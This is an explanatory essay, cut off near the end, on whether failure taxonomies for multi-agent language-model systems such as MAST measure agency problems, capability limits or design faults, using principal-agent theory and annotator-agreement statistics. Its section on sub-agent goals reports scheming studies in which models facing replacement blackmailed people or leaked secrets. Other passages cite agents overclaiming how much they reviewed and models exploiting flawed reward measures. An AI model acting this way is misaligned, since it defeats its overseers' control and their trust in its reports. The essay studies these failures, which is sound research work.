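# Do catalogues of multi-agent AI failures measure agency problems or capability limits?

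## Agency problems, capability limits and design faults

In current AI engineering, a multi-agent system consists of several language-model agents that exchange messages to complete a task. Each agent has its own prompt, which sets its role, and its own context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. Often one agent supervises the others by splitting up the job, assigning the parts to sub-agents and assembling their results. To find out why such systems fail, researchers collect traces, which are full records of individual runs, including messages, tool calls and outputs. They label the traces using a failure taxonomy, a fixed list of named kinds of failure with definitions. Researchers at Berkeley released the best-known taxonomy, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), in 2025. It lists fourteen kinds of failure, called failure modes.

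A label records that something went wrong, but may not explain why. Suppose a supervising agent has to order parts and sends a sub-agent to read the supplier's contract, which says that prices rise on the first of the month. The sub-agent reads the contract but leaves that clause out of its summary. The supervisor orders on the second, and the company pays the higher price.

This may be a capability limit, where the model failed to connect the clause on page forty of a long file with the order but showed no sign of pursuing another goal. It may be an agency problem, where the sub-agent was pursuing something other than the company's interest and the supervisor could not fully observe it. For example, the sub-agent might belong to a broker who earns a commission on late orders. Or it may be a design fault, where the system's builders told the sub-agent to summarise the delivery terms in fifty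 words and never asked it to report prices. Apart from the wording of the prompt, the trace could look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common. A better model would fix the capability limit, a different commission would fix the agency problem, and a rewritten prompt would fix the design fault.

### Hidden information and diverging interests

Economists have studied disloyal delegation for half a century as principal-agent theory. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service that involves delegating some decision-making authority. They argued that if both parties maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the agent will sometimes act against the principal's interest. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which for them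 includes budget limits, pay rules and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The agent can spend money on "bonding", or guarantees of good conduct. The agent's decisions normally still diverge somewhat from the principal's interest, and Jensen and Meckling called the money value of this divergence the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. Other writers speak of agency loss, the gap between the outcome the principal wants and the one it gets.

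The principal's difficulty is partly that it cannot observe everything the agent does or knows. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished hidden action from hidden information. Effort is the typical hidden action. For example, a patient cannot check whether a physician was as diligent as possible. With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent did and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. Economists often call these moral hazard and adverse selection, terms from insurance that Arrow thought fitted only special cases. Arrow also pointed out that luck must affect the result, because otherwise the principal could infer the agent's action from it.

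Hidden action is common among language-model agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed sets of files. In half the runs the models were told to use sub-agents, and in the other half they were not allowed to. Requiring sub-agents raised average file coverage from 86.9% to 97.3% and average reading depth from 67.0% to 87.3%, but the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. The recipient of such a review cannot see how much the agent read, which is the information gap that agency theory describes. This gap does not show whether the agent misreported for its own ends or kept poor track of what it had read.

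A gap in information alone does not create an agency problem. Economists use team theory to study groups whose members all want the same thing. Radner (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as having common interests and beliefs, while its members control different decisions and may act on different information. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, observed that standard team problems contain no incentive problem because they contain no conflict of interest. A team can still perform badly if its members lack the information their decisions require. Team theory studies how to allocate decisions and information among members, so it is in effect the economics of design faults. Groves introduces conflict in his model of a conglomerate, whose head allocates resources according to unit managers' reports. A manager who cares only about one unit's payoff may then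 gain by sending the head false information.

The conflict need not involve malice. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived it solely from the agent's dislike of effort. The agent's utility is U(w) − V(a), where w is pay, a is effort and V is the disutility of effort, which rises with a. The principal sees only the outcome x, which depends on effort and luck, so pay can depend only on x. Paying by results exposes a risk-averse agent to luck, so the best contract balances motivating effort against limiting the agent's risk. In Holmstrom's numerical example, a repairman's work determines how long a machine is likely to run, and the best contract based on running time alone produces half the effort that the principal could get by observing effort directly.

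A footnote in the same article describes a case very close to a capability limit. The agent doesn't mind effort up to some ceiling and can't exert any beyond it. It therefore works up to the ceiling without any incentive, and hidden action causes no loss. A bonus would not produce more effort, even if the principal wanted it.

Holmstrom's main theorem also applies to failure taxonomies, although he did not write it for them. An additional signal y, such as a report on which component of a machine broke, can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action a beyond what the outcome x already carries. The signal is worthless when the joint density of outcome and signal factors as f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a), because y is then unrelated to the action once x is known. The same test applies to failure labels. The label "The fact did not reach the supervisor"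 restates the outcome. A label is evidence of an agency problem only if, among runs that ended equally badly, it distinguishes between actions the sub-agent might have taken.

### The gold-mine example

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents and introduces it with the example of a gold mine. A miner either works hard, at a personal cost of 10, or shirks at no cost. The employer cannot see how hard the miner works, only whether the find is good, worth $2,000, or poor, worth $500. The probability of a good find is two-thirds if the miner works hard and one-third if the miner shirks.

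With a fixed wage the miner shirks, since effort costs 10 and earns nothing extra. The employer foresees this, pays the lowest possible wage, zero, and expects ⅓ × 2,000 + ⅔ × 500 = $1,000. Now let the employer pay a bonus b for a good find and nothing for a poor one. Hard work is worth the miner's while if

⅔b − 10 ≥ ⅓b, that is, if b ≥ 30.

Rauba and colleagues put the threshold at $100, which does not follow from their figures if the miner values each dollar equally. Their profit figure is consistent with a $100 bonus, since hard work yields $1,500 on average, the bonus costs $67 on average, and the employer keeps about $1,433. With the $30 bonus, the employer would keep $1,480. The error does not change the lesson of the example. An employer who could watch the miner would pay $10 for hard work and nothing for shirking, and would keep $1,490. Hidden effort therefore costs the employer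 $490 under a fixed wage, but only $10 under the smallest bonus that induces hard work.

Incentives don't help when trying harder wouldn't improve the result. If a miner is too weak to dig any deeper, a good find stays one-third likely however hard he tries, so the $30 bonus costs the employer $10 on average without improving the odds. Nor does a bonus help if the shaft is in the wrong place, because no miner, however strong or loyal, will find much gold there. In both cases the employer's ledger shows a run of poor finds, just as it does with the shirker.

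### Do sub-agents want anything else?

Rauba and colleagues hold that a delegated multi-agent system should count as a principal-agent problem when it has information asymmetry and conflicting goals. They argue that delegated multi-agent systems have both.

Their argument about information is persuasive. A sub-agent reads documents and tool outputs that never enter the supervisor's context. The supervisor cannot interpret the sub-agent's internal computation and usually does not see its reasoning traces. Copying everything across is possible in principle, but context windows are finite, models lose information in long contexts, and a supervisor that had to process all its sub-agents' intermediate work would gain little by delegating. The contract clause in the opening example was private information in this sense, regardless of why it was left out of the summary.

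Rauba and colleagues offer less support for the claim that goals diverge. Their formal argument establishes only that unobserved task-relevant information exists. For diverging goals they rely on studies of scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims that their principals did not intend. They cite simulations in which models faced replacement or a conflict of goals. In some of these, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. Scheming of this kind fits the economic categories. A model that misbehaves now and hides it is a case of moral hazard, and a model that feigns good character to win trust and deployment is a case of adverse selection. But the experimenters built the threat or the conflict into the scenario, and a sub-agent with a contract to summarise normally faces neither. Rauba and colleagues answer the objections that models are not rational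 maximisers, that better technology could remove the information gap, and that economic mechanisms might not work on AI. They do not address the objection that most sub-agents may have no separate goal to pursue, in which case Groves's team is the better model.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) lean towards that objection in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They write that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", with a footnote on exceptions that researchers have produced in controlled settings. They add that an agent without an agenda can still depart from its principal's purpose, for example when training rewarded an imperfect measure of the goal and the model learned to exploit it. They also expect the situation to change entirely once agents act for different people and firms.

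In that kind of market, an agency problem can arise without a scheming model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses an agent whose pay depends on the computation it uses. This gives the agent, or the business behind it, a reason to choose a model and a token budget that do not suit the client. The proposed remedy, like the gold miner's bonus, is a contract that gives the agent a share of the value of its output.

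There is some direct evidence that current models respond to payoffs of this sort. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which each agent must choose between options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of its own. That agent may then post a warning, which the endangered agent may or may not use. Malenfant can therefore measure separately whether agents acquire a fact, pass it on and act on it, three stages that a single failure label can easily combine.

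In one version of the game, the agent played with scripted partners, and only the fee k and the agent's share α of the team's reward varied. Paying to find the fact always helped the team, but it benefited the agent itself only when α exceeded 0.35 + k. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid just below this threshold, paid 68.9% of the time at it, and always paid just above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 paid 14.8% of the time just below the threshold and 100% of the time at it. Anthropic's Fable 5 hardly responded to the threshold, and paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off. All three models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so arithmetic ability does not explain the difference in their behavior.

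These results support the claim that capable models can leave a useful fact unfound because finding it costs them more than they gain. They are weaker evidence about ordinary systems, because the game assigns each agent a private payoff, and a model that refuses to pay more than its own gain is following the objective it was given. A model's generosity also does not carry over between settings. In the full game, without scripted partners, Fable 5 chose to find the fact 55.6% of the time when the fee was zero and 5.6% of the time when the fee was 0.15.

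### What each explanation predicts

Since a single trace seldom settles the cause, the more promising course is to change something and see whether the failure goes away.

| Explanation | Use a stronger model | Change incentives or monitoring | Change prompts, roles or message routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Failure fades | Incentives do nothing; monitoring may catch the error | Helps if the change makes the task easier |
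| Agency problem | Failure may persist | Failure responds | Helps if the change alters what the agent gains or what the principal sees |
| Design fault | Failure persists | Little effect | Failure goes away |

A failure caused by a capability limit should also fade when ordinary software takes over the hard step, but the experimenter has to choose that step carefully. Suppose a search program marks the price clause in the contract and leaves the summary to the sub-agent. A sub-agent that had merely missed the clause will now report it, while one that had a reason to withhold it will still leave it out. If the program instead sent the clause straight to the supervisor, the failure would disappear under all three explanations, so the experiment could not distinguish between them.

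The predictions in the table are tendencies, and some of them overlap. A strong model might mention the price rise even if its brief asked only about delivery, so better models can hide a design fault. Monitoring catches honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. The same difficulty arises with human agents. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, assumed that agents are honest and dutiful but of limited competence, and derived essentially the same predictions as standard agency theory, with one exception. If that is right, losses to the principal do not show that anyone was self-seeking, even when they follow a pattern that agency theory predicted.

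The causes can also combine. In *Understanding Agency Problems in Headquarters-Subsidiary Relationships in Multinational Corporations*, Kostova, Nell and Hoenen (2018) treat self-interest and limited rationality as two scales that vary independently. A competent but self-interested subsidiary behaves opportunistically, while a loyal but limited one makes errors. A subsidiary that is both self-interested and limited is unpredictable and may even harm itself, for example by hiding its problems from headquarters to look good and so never getting the help it needs.

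Something similar happens with models. When the fee in Malenfant's full game rose from zero to 0.40, the rate at which a model called Muse Spark 1.1 paid for the fact fell from 76.7% to 3.3%, which looks like a response to incentives. Over the same range, the share of its episodes with validly formatted answers fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, which looks more like a breakdown in performance. Design can also contribute to a failure. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where it means a difference in standing or skill so steep that it impedes communication. A capable supervisor may assume knowledge that its sub-agent lacks and send too vague a request, and a sub-agent trained to please may not question it. If a fact is lost as a result, the vague request, the sub-agent's ignorance and its deference have all contributed, and an annotator who must pick one cause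 will leave out the other two.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Before anyone can ask what a label means, different people have to apply it in the same way. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for the amount that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare failures. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 cases for a given failure mode. Each marks 10 as failures, and 8 of those are the same. They disagree on 4 cases, so raw agreement is 96%. But two people who each marked 10 cases at random would both say "failure" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "no failure" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.96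 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78.

If the two annotators had agreed on only 1 of the 10 failures each marked, they would still have agreed on 82 of the 100 decisions, but kappa would have been zero. A high kappa shows that the annotators interpreted the definition the same way, but annotators can agree perfectly that a sub-agent "withheld" a price clause even when it never detected the clause.

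## How MAST was built and how far its labels can be reproduced

MAST's best-known reliability figure, a kappa of 0.88, measures how well three people agreed on ten traces. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports it in the same abstract as a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces, so a reader could easily take it to describe that dataset, which was labelled by a language model.

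### From traces to a list of failures

The Berkeley team started with five open-source frameworks, which are software packages that set up several agents and pass messages between them. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies. In ChatDev, agents acting as a chief executive, a technology chief, a programmer and a reviewer write a program together. HyperAgent works on existing code, and AppWorld gives agents errands in simulated everyday apps. AG2 is a general toolkit, which the team used to have a "student" agent and an assistant solve mathematics problems. The team picked these systems for variety, not as a random sample of the multi-agent systems in use, so MAST's counts can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail in general.

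ChatDev got only a third of the tasks right on ProgramDev, the team's own programming benchmark, so the team had plenty of failures to study. The agents ran on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced several times. The failure frequencies therefore describe systems from early 2025, though the definitions may stay useful for longer.

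These runs produced about 150 traces for the taxonomy, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. Six expert annotators analysed them using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a hypothesis. In the first step, open coding, an annotator reads a trace and attaches a short description wherever something goes wrong, such as "reviewer approves the program without running it". In the second, constant comparison, the annotators compare each new description with the earlier ones and decide whether it describes the same kind of failure or needs its own entry. They stop at saturation, when further traces no longer produce new entries.

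Open coding helps with the question of agency and capability because nobody began by assuming that agents shirk or that they are incompetent. But it can only record what a reader finds in the trace, and the trace usually doesn't show what caused the failure.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides a rough way to judge whether MAST's 150 traces were enough to reach saturation. It applies 26 detailed labels to 3,211 failed runs and reports how many of those labels appear in random samples of different sizes. Samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but on average only 80.8% of the detailed labels. That share rose to 91.9% with 200 runs and 99.2% with 2,000. If MAST's traces were similar, 150 would have been enough to find the broad categories but would have missed perhaps a tenth of the detailed failures, or somewhat more. The labels that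 took longest to appear included sycophancy and poor information sharing, which are among the most relevant to agency problems. The comparison is loose because the systems differ and because recognising a failure that already has a label is easier than defining a new one.

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, MAST's creators (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) later argued that no catalogue fixed in advance, even one built from a larger sample, can cover failures that depend on a system's particular roles or subject matter. They had software generate a separate taxonomy for each of six domains. On average, two of these taxonomies shared only 14% of their combined codes.

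### Changes between versions

An early version of MAST, in the workshop paper *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, used four annotators and had eighteen failure modes in four categories. The March 2025 preprint used six annotators and had fourteen modes in three categories. The team later added two more frameworks, Magentic-One and OpenManus, and then expanded the collection from about 200 traces to more than 1,600. The taxonomy still came from the original 150 or so traces, so most of the expansion added labels rather than new human analysis.

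The first of MAST's three categories was named "specification issues" in a preprint version and is named "system design issues" in the conference version. It includes cases where agents disobey the task, repeat steps or lose track of the conversation. Both names imply that the people who set up the system caused these failures, but a weak model might also repeat a step when given good instructions. The annotators could see the repetition in the trace, but the cause implied by the category name is their own interpretation.

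An early count put 41.8% of labels in this first category, 36.9% in inter-agent misalignment and 21.3% in task verification. The team took the lack of a dominant category as a sign of balanced coverage. This is weak evidence because a category's size depends on where the team drew its boundaries. Merging two of the three would have produced a dominant category from the same traces.

### Three rounds of labelling

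To test whether different people could apply the list in the same way, three annotators independently labelled the same five traces. They discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, then repeated the exercise twice, with five traces each time. The first version of the paper gives kappas of 0.24, 0.92 and 0.84 for the three rounds. The mean of the last two is 0.88, the figure still in the abstract.

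Leaving out the first round is defensible, since its purpose was to find faults in the definitions, but the published figure then rests on ten traces. Kappa can vary a lot in samples this small. If annotators mark about 15% of the boxes, roughly the rate implied by the team's later figures, one extra disagreement in a round of five traces lowers the kappa between two annotators by about 0.05. Two extra disagreements could therefore explain the drop from 0.92 to 0.84.

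The team's released data also raises the question of which version of the taxonomy the annotators used. A file of human labels covers 19 traces and four successive drafts of the taxonomy, which list 18, 17, 17 and 14 failure modes. The first three drafts were probably used in the three annotation rounds, which would account for 15 of the traces and leave four for the last draft.

| Set | Traces | Modes in the draft | Kappa |
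|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Round 3 | 5 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Further set | 4 | 14 | possibly 0.79 (see below) |

If this reconstruction is right, the 0.88 measures agreement on a draft with seventeen modes, and human agreement on the fourteen published modes has been tested on only four traces. That would not discredit the figure. If the team got from seventeen to fourteen by merging similar modes, agreement would more likely have risen than fallen, because annotators who had disagreed over which of two similar modes applied would now agree.

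The rise in agreement from 0.24 to 0.92 shows that much of the early disagreement came from the wording of the definitions. After arguing through the borderline cases, the annotators read the definitions alike and applied them consistently to further traces. A catalogue is not much use without this consistency, but the result gives less assurance that people who took no part in those discussions would apply the written definitions the same way.

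Agreement between annotators does not show what caused a failure, and revising the definitions to improve agreement can even remove causes from the labels. In the example of the supplier's contract, suppose that three annotators first disagree about whether the missing price clause counts as "information withholding". One thinks "withholding" implies intent, another thinks the sub-agent just missed the clause, and the third is unsure. They could settle this by agreeing to mark the mode whenever an agent had a fact in its context that another agent needed and did not pass it on. All three would then mark the case, and kappa would rise, but only because they had dropped the question of why the sub-agent left the fact out.

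Revising definitions until people agree tends to remove causes from the labels, because it favours features that everyone can see in the trace, and motives and abilities are rarely visible there. The resulting label only restates the outcome, so it fails the test that Holmstrom's theorem suggests. A high kappa might even indicate that the annotators kept causes out.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their later work. Their software accepts a new taxonomy only after four language-model annotators have labelled sets of five traces, discussed their differences and reached a mean pairwise kappa of at least 0.75. If they fall short, the software merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again. This closely resembles the original procedure, with models in place of people. The researchers point out that passing the test shows that the codes are applied consistently, not that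 they are correct. They use separate labels by human experts to check correctness. They also avoid saying that they "infer" a taxonomy from traces, because they hold that the traces contain no true taxonomy to recover.

### The o1 judge

Experts take a long time to read traces of this length, so the team built an LLM judge, a language model that labels traces in place of a person. The judge is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. It receives a trace and the definitions of the fourteen modes, and marks each one as present or absent.

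With only the definitions in its prompt, the judge agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.58. When the team added worked examples, kappa rose to 0.77. The written definitions may convey only part of what the annotators had in mind, and the examples may supply some of what the annotators had learned by discussing cases. Alternatively, o1 may have struggled to match abstract definitions to very long records, which would be a capability limit in the judge itself. The two kappa values are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

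In the better set-up, recall was 0.77 and precision was 0.83. The judge thus found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had marked 83% of the failures that it reported. It missed nearly one failure in four, and about one in six of its reports had no human label behind it. (That recall and kappa are both 0.77 is a coincidence.)

The team also reported 94% accuracy, but a judge that answered "no" every time would have scored about 85% while detecting no failures. The 85% follows from the judge's other scores. Suppose people marked a share p of all the yes-or-no decisions as failures. The judge missed 23% of those, or 0.23p. It correctly reported the other 0.77p, and since these were 83% of everything it reported, its false reports came to 0.77p × 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.16p. The errors total 0.39p. At 94% accuracy, errors make up 6% of all decisions, so p is about 15%, and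 people answered "no" to about 85% of them.

Later researchers have treated these results as a standard. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, cites MAST's 94% and 0.77 as a reference point for its own 87.5% agreement on the main failure in each trace. The comparison is unfair to the newer study because picking the same main failure out of fourteen is harder than agreeing on fourteen separate yes-or-no questions when most of the answers are "no". *Ask Your Advisor* is more careful in interpreting MAST labels, using them to describe the mix of remaining failures without claiming that particular consultations caused them.

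The documentation of the evidence for the judge has two gaps. The first is that successive versions of the MAST paper describe the validation set differently, so it is hard to tell how far its traces were separate from those that had shaped the definitions. If they overlapped, the 0.77 would be somewhat inflated, because the definitions would already have fitted the overlapping cases well.

The second concerns a kappa of 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the taxonomy. One passage attributes this result to the judge, and another to human annotators. If it is the judge's result, the judge did about as well on unfamiliar systems as on familiar ones. If it is the annotators' result, it shows that the definitions carry over to new systems when people apply them, but nobody has shown the same for the judge, even though it went on to label traces from Magentic-One and OpenManus. Three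 people labelled the four extra traces in the human file, which contains no labels by the judge. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the result is the annotators'.

### Why a pooled kappa says little about rare modes

All these figures pool the modes, so the common modes dominate. Information withholding, the mode that sounds most like an agency problem, accounts for 0.85% of the labels. If annotators mark 15% of boxes, ten traces with fourteen modes each yield about 21 labels, of which about 0.2 would be for information withholding. The ten traces behind the 0.88 figure may well have contained no case of it.

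Even if they did contain some, the pooled figure could hide complete disagreement about them. Suppose two annotators check ten traces for fourteen modes, making 140 decisions each. On thirteen of the modes they agree perfectly and mark the same 18 failures. On information withholding, each marks two traces, with no overlap. They therefore agree on 136 of 140 decisions, or 97.1%. Since each has marked 20 failures in total, chance would produce about 75.5% agreement, and the pooled kappa is 0.88. For information withholding alone, they agree on six of the ten traces when chance would produce agreement on 6.8, so kappa is −0.25, which is worse than chance.

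This example is invented, and nothing suggests that MAST's annotators disagreed in this way. But kappa can vary widely between labels in real data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports one set of labels in which kappa was 0.92 for a failure called "the confidence trap" and 0.32 for "the drift", although raw agreement was above 90% for both.

The judge may also be less accurate on rare modes than its pooled scores suggest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces contain information withholding. With a recall of 0.77, the judge finds about 8 of them. If it also wrongly reports the mode in 1% of the other 990, it adds about 10 false cases, and more than half of its reports for this mode are wrong. Its pooled precision could still be 0.83, because errors in such a rare mode hardly affect the total. The actual error rate for this mode could be higher or lower than in this example, and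 the pooled figures are compatible with either. The 0.85% therefore has an unknown margin of error, and a researcher couldn't safely use it to argue that agents seldom withhold information from each other.

### What the released dataset contains

The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, eight benchmarks and five models or model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama. For each trace, it gives the judge's answer on each mode, with blanks where no answer is available. Human labels exist only in the separate file of 19 traces, so at least 1,623 traces in the full dataset, or about 99%, have only machine labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists a smaller edition with 1,242 traces and also names o1 as the source of the labels.

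The description "annotated traces" is accurate, but someone who has just read about expert annotators may think experts labelled the full dataset. A chart of how often each mode occurs in that dataset shows o1's labels. This may matter little for common modes and large differences, because a judge with a kappa of 0.77 will usually get the broad pattern right. It matters more for small differences between systems, especially if the judge makes more errors on one system's message format than on another's.

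In several of the first ten ChatDev traces in the dataset, the judge reported none of the first twelve modes. It reported information withholding in only one of the ten, along with seven other modes: disobeying the task, step repetition, ignorance of when to stop, failure to ask for clarification, task derailment, a mismatch between reasoning and action, and premature termination. For that trace, one public copy of the dataset also marks a ninth mode, ignoring another agent's input, but another copy marks it "no". With eight or nine problems reported in a single run, the withholding label doesn't show whether the missing information caused the failure or was a by-product of a run that was already failing.

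The file of human annotations records each of the three annotators' answers separately, so it could in principle show how well people agree on each mode. The team published only pooled kappas, and the dataset's description gives no figures by mode. Calculating them now would not help much, because the codes changed from draft to draft and the rounds can't simply be combined. By the reconstruction above, only four traces use the final list. If nobody marked a mode in those four traces, observed and chance agreement would both be 100%, and kappa would be undefined.

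A useful test of information withholding would need a different sample. If the full dataset has labels at about the same 15% rate, the judge marked this mode as present in roughly 30 of the 1,642 traces. People who had not helped write the definitions could label those traces and an equal number that the judge had marked "no", without knowing which were which. The first group would show how often people agree with the judge when it finds the mode, and the second would show whether it often misses cases. They would still have to rerun the tasks with something changed to learn why the information went missing.

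## Later checks on whether failure labels are reliable

In 2026 several researchers tested failure labels more thoroughly than MAST's creators had. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), one of the most informative of these tests, audited a taxonomy of the errors that single models, rather than multi-agent systems, make in school mathematics.

Beesetty gave twelve models 22 word problems, built from eight templates by changing the numbers, across eleven languages. Of the 2,316 usable records, 1,546 were wrong answers. As the judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 checked each answer and looked for evidence of three kinds of failure. In "compositional collapse", the model notices a necessary part of the problem but then drops or misapplies it, much as a sub-agent might read a price clause and leave it out of its summary. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but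 a later error spreads through the rest. "Format instability" means a broken output format. Wrong answers with no evidence of any of these went into a residual category.

### How the order of categories changes their shares

The judge could find evidence of several failures in one record, but Beesetty wanted only one label per record. A program therefore tested the categories in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and kept the first match. The order determined the label for the 50.1% of failures that fitted more than one category. Nearly all of these showed both collapse and drift.

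Suppose 100 failures include 30 with only collapse, 20 with only drift and 50 with both. If the program tests for collapse first, it reports 80% collapse and 20% drift. If it tests for drift first, it reports 30% collapse and 70% drift for the same model behavior.

In Beesetty's data, collapse made up between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on which of six possible orders the program used to test for them. Testing for drift before collapse changed the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Beesetty withdrew the original finding that collapse was the most common failure in every model.

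The order can also reverse a comparison between models. With collapse first, it accounts for 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures and 90.2% of those of Neural-Chat-7b, a much weaker model. With drift first, collapse accounts for 51.6% of Sonnet 5's failures but only about 18% of Neural-Chat's, because most of Neural-Chat's failures show both. Sonnet 5 was judging its own work here, so judge bias may partly explain its unusually low overlap. Whether such shares support the claim that a failure fades in stronger models can therefore depend on the order.

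This tie-break does not affect MAST directly, because MAST's judge gives a separate yes or no for each mode, so a trace can have several labels. In the example above, it would report collapse in 80% of failures and drift in 70%, whatever the order. The overlap becomes a problem again when someone converts the labels into shares of a total, as in MAST's early count by category. Half the failures in the example would then count twice, and collapse and drift would make up 53% and 47% of labels, not of runs.

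Researchers who use MAST also need a tie-break when they ask for one main failure per trace, as *Ask Your Advisor* and *Repair or Resample?* (2026) both do. In the second study, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.62 on the main category. No program fixed the order there, so annotators who saw two failures had to choose one, and the reported shares depend on how they chose.

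### Agreement on the answer but not the reason

Beesetty then asked native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, to read 179 of the transcripts. They judged whether each final answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the cause was collapse, meaning that the model had picked up on an important detail but later lost or mishandled it. The reviewers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on correctness (kappa 0.93), but their agreement on collapse was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.09).

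The reviewers answered the question about collapse for 142 transcripts. Both they and the judge marked collapse as present in 38 and absent in 34. Only the judge marked it as present in 56, and only the reviewers did in 14. The reviewers and the judge therefore agreed on 51% of the transcripts, compared with the 46% expected by chance.

A kappa this low could mean that nobody can apply the category consistently, or that this judge applies it differently from people. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 transcripts. On the 121 where the second reviewers gave a definite answer, the two sets of reviewers agreed at a kappa of 0.66, while neither set's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.10. People could apply the category consistently, so the problem lay with the judge or its instructions.

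Beesetty next gave the same model the instructions the people had received. On the 106 transcripts where the model and the second reviewers both gave definite answers, their kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.15 under the original prompt. Agreement between the model's answers under the two prompts was only 0.20.

Under the original prompt, the model had to search every transcript for evidence of each failure, while people answered one yes-or-no question. The prompt also counted details that the solver had "noticed or invented", gave no example, and instructed the model to use the reference answer. Beesetty changed all of this at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. The agreement between people may also depend on their instructions, since both groups saw the same example and may have drawn the same narrow interpretation from it.

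The 0.09 figure does not measure the accuracy of MAST's judge, which matched human labels much better. But the instructions probably affected MAST's judge too. It also did better once its prompt included worked examples, and Beesetty's experiment makes it more plausible that the earlier prompt was at fault rather than the model's ability to read long traces. The experiment also shows why a judge needs checking again whenever someone changes its prompt, even if the model stays the same.

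High agreement between human labellers does not guarantee a reliable LLM judge either. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, had two people label 300 outputs from single models, with a kappa of 0.906. The two agreed perfectly on "confidence snowballing", where an early error carries through otherwise correct reasoning, and on "overcounting", where a model finds the right result but continues needlessly. On another 600 outputs, two LLM judges agreed on none of the 36 snowballing cases and only one of the 13 overcounting cases. As in MAST, people labelled a sample and an LLM judge labelled the full set, which in this study was 30,000 outputs.

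### A faulty question counted as a faulty model

Beesetty's judge reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of reviewers did. Much of the excess came from one pair of problems about dogs and their puppies. In the English version, one owner's 702 puppies all have spots, so 801 of 900 puppies are spotted and the answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit the fact that those 702 puppies have spots. A model that reads either translation correctly counts 99 spotted puppies out of 900 and answers 11%.

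The judge labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese failures on these problems as collapse, while the two groups of native speakers labelled only 4 and 8 that way. When both problems are excluded in every language, the judge applies the label 1.17 times as often as the reviewers, down from 1.81 times. Kappa rises only to 0.18, so the faulty translation explains much of the judge's excess but little of the disagreement over individual cases.

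In the terms used for agents, the judge labelled a fault in the task as a capability limit. The same could happen in a multi-agent trace if a supervisor's brief omits a fact that the reference answer requires. A second LLM judge might not reveal the mistake. Beesetty also tried DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge, and it agreed more with the first judge than with either group of people.

### Describing failures before seeing the list

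*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studies debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In most tests of agreement, annotators have a list of failures and may see only what is on it. To avoid this, the researchers had three annotators each describe what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates before seeing the taxonomy. The researchers could then match 93.4% of the errors to a detailed label in the taxonomy and 98.1% to one of its six broad categories.

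This is good evidence that the list covers what people notice. It is weaker evidence that the labels are precise, because the researchers did the matching themselves and a label such as "premature consensus" can fit many different descriptions.

The annotators then saw the taxonomy and marked every label that applied. Their average Jaccard agreement was 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on detailed labels. Jaccard agreement is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If each marks three labels and two of those match, their agreement is 2/4, or 0.5. Unlike kappa, Jaccard agreement doesn't correct for chance.

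The automatic labels scored 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on detailed ones against the final human labels. These scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (labels assigned + true labels)

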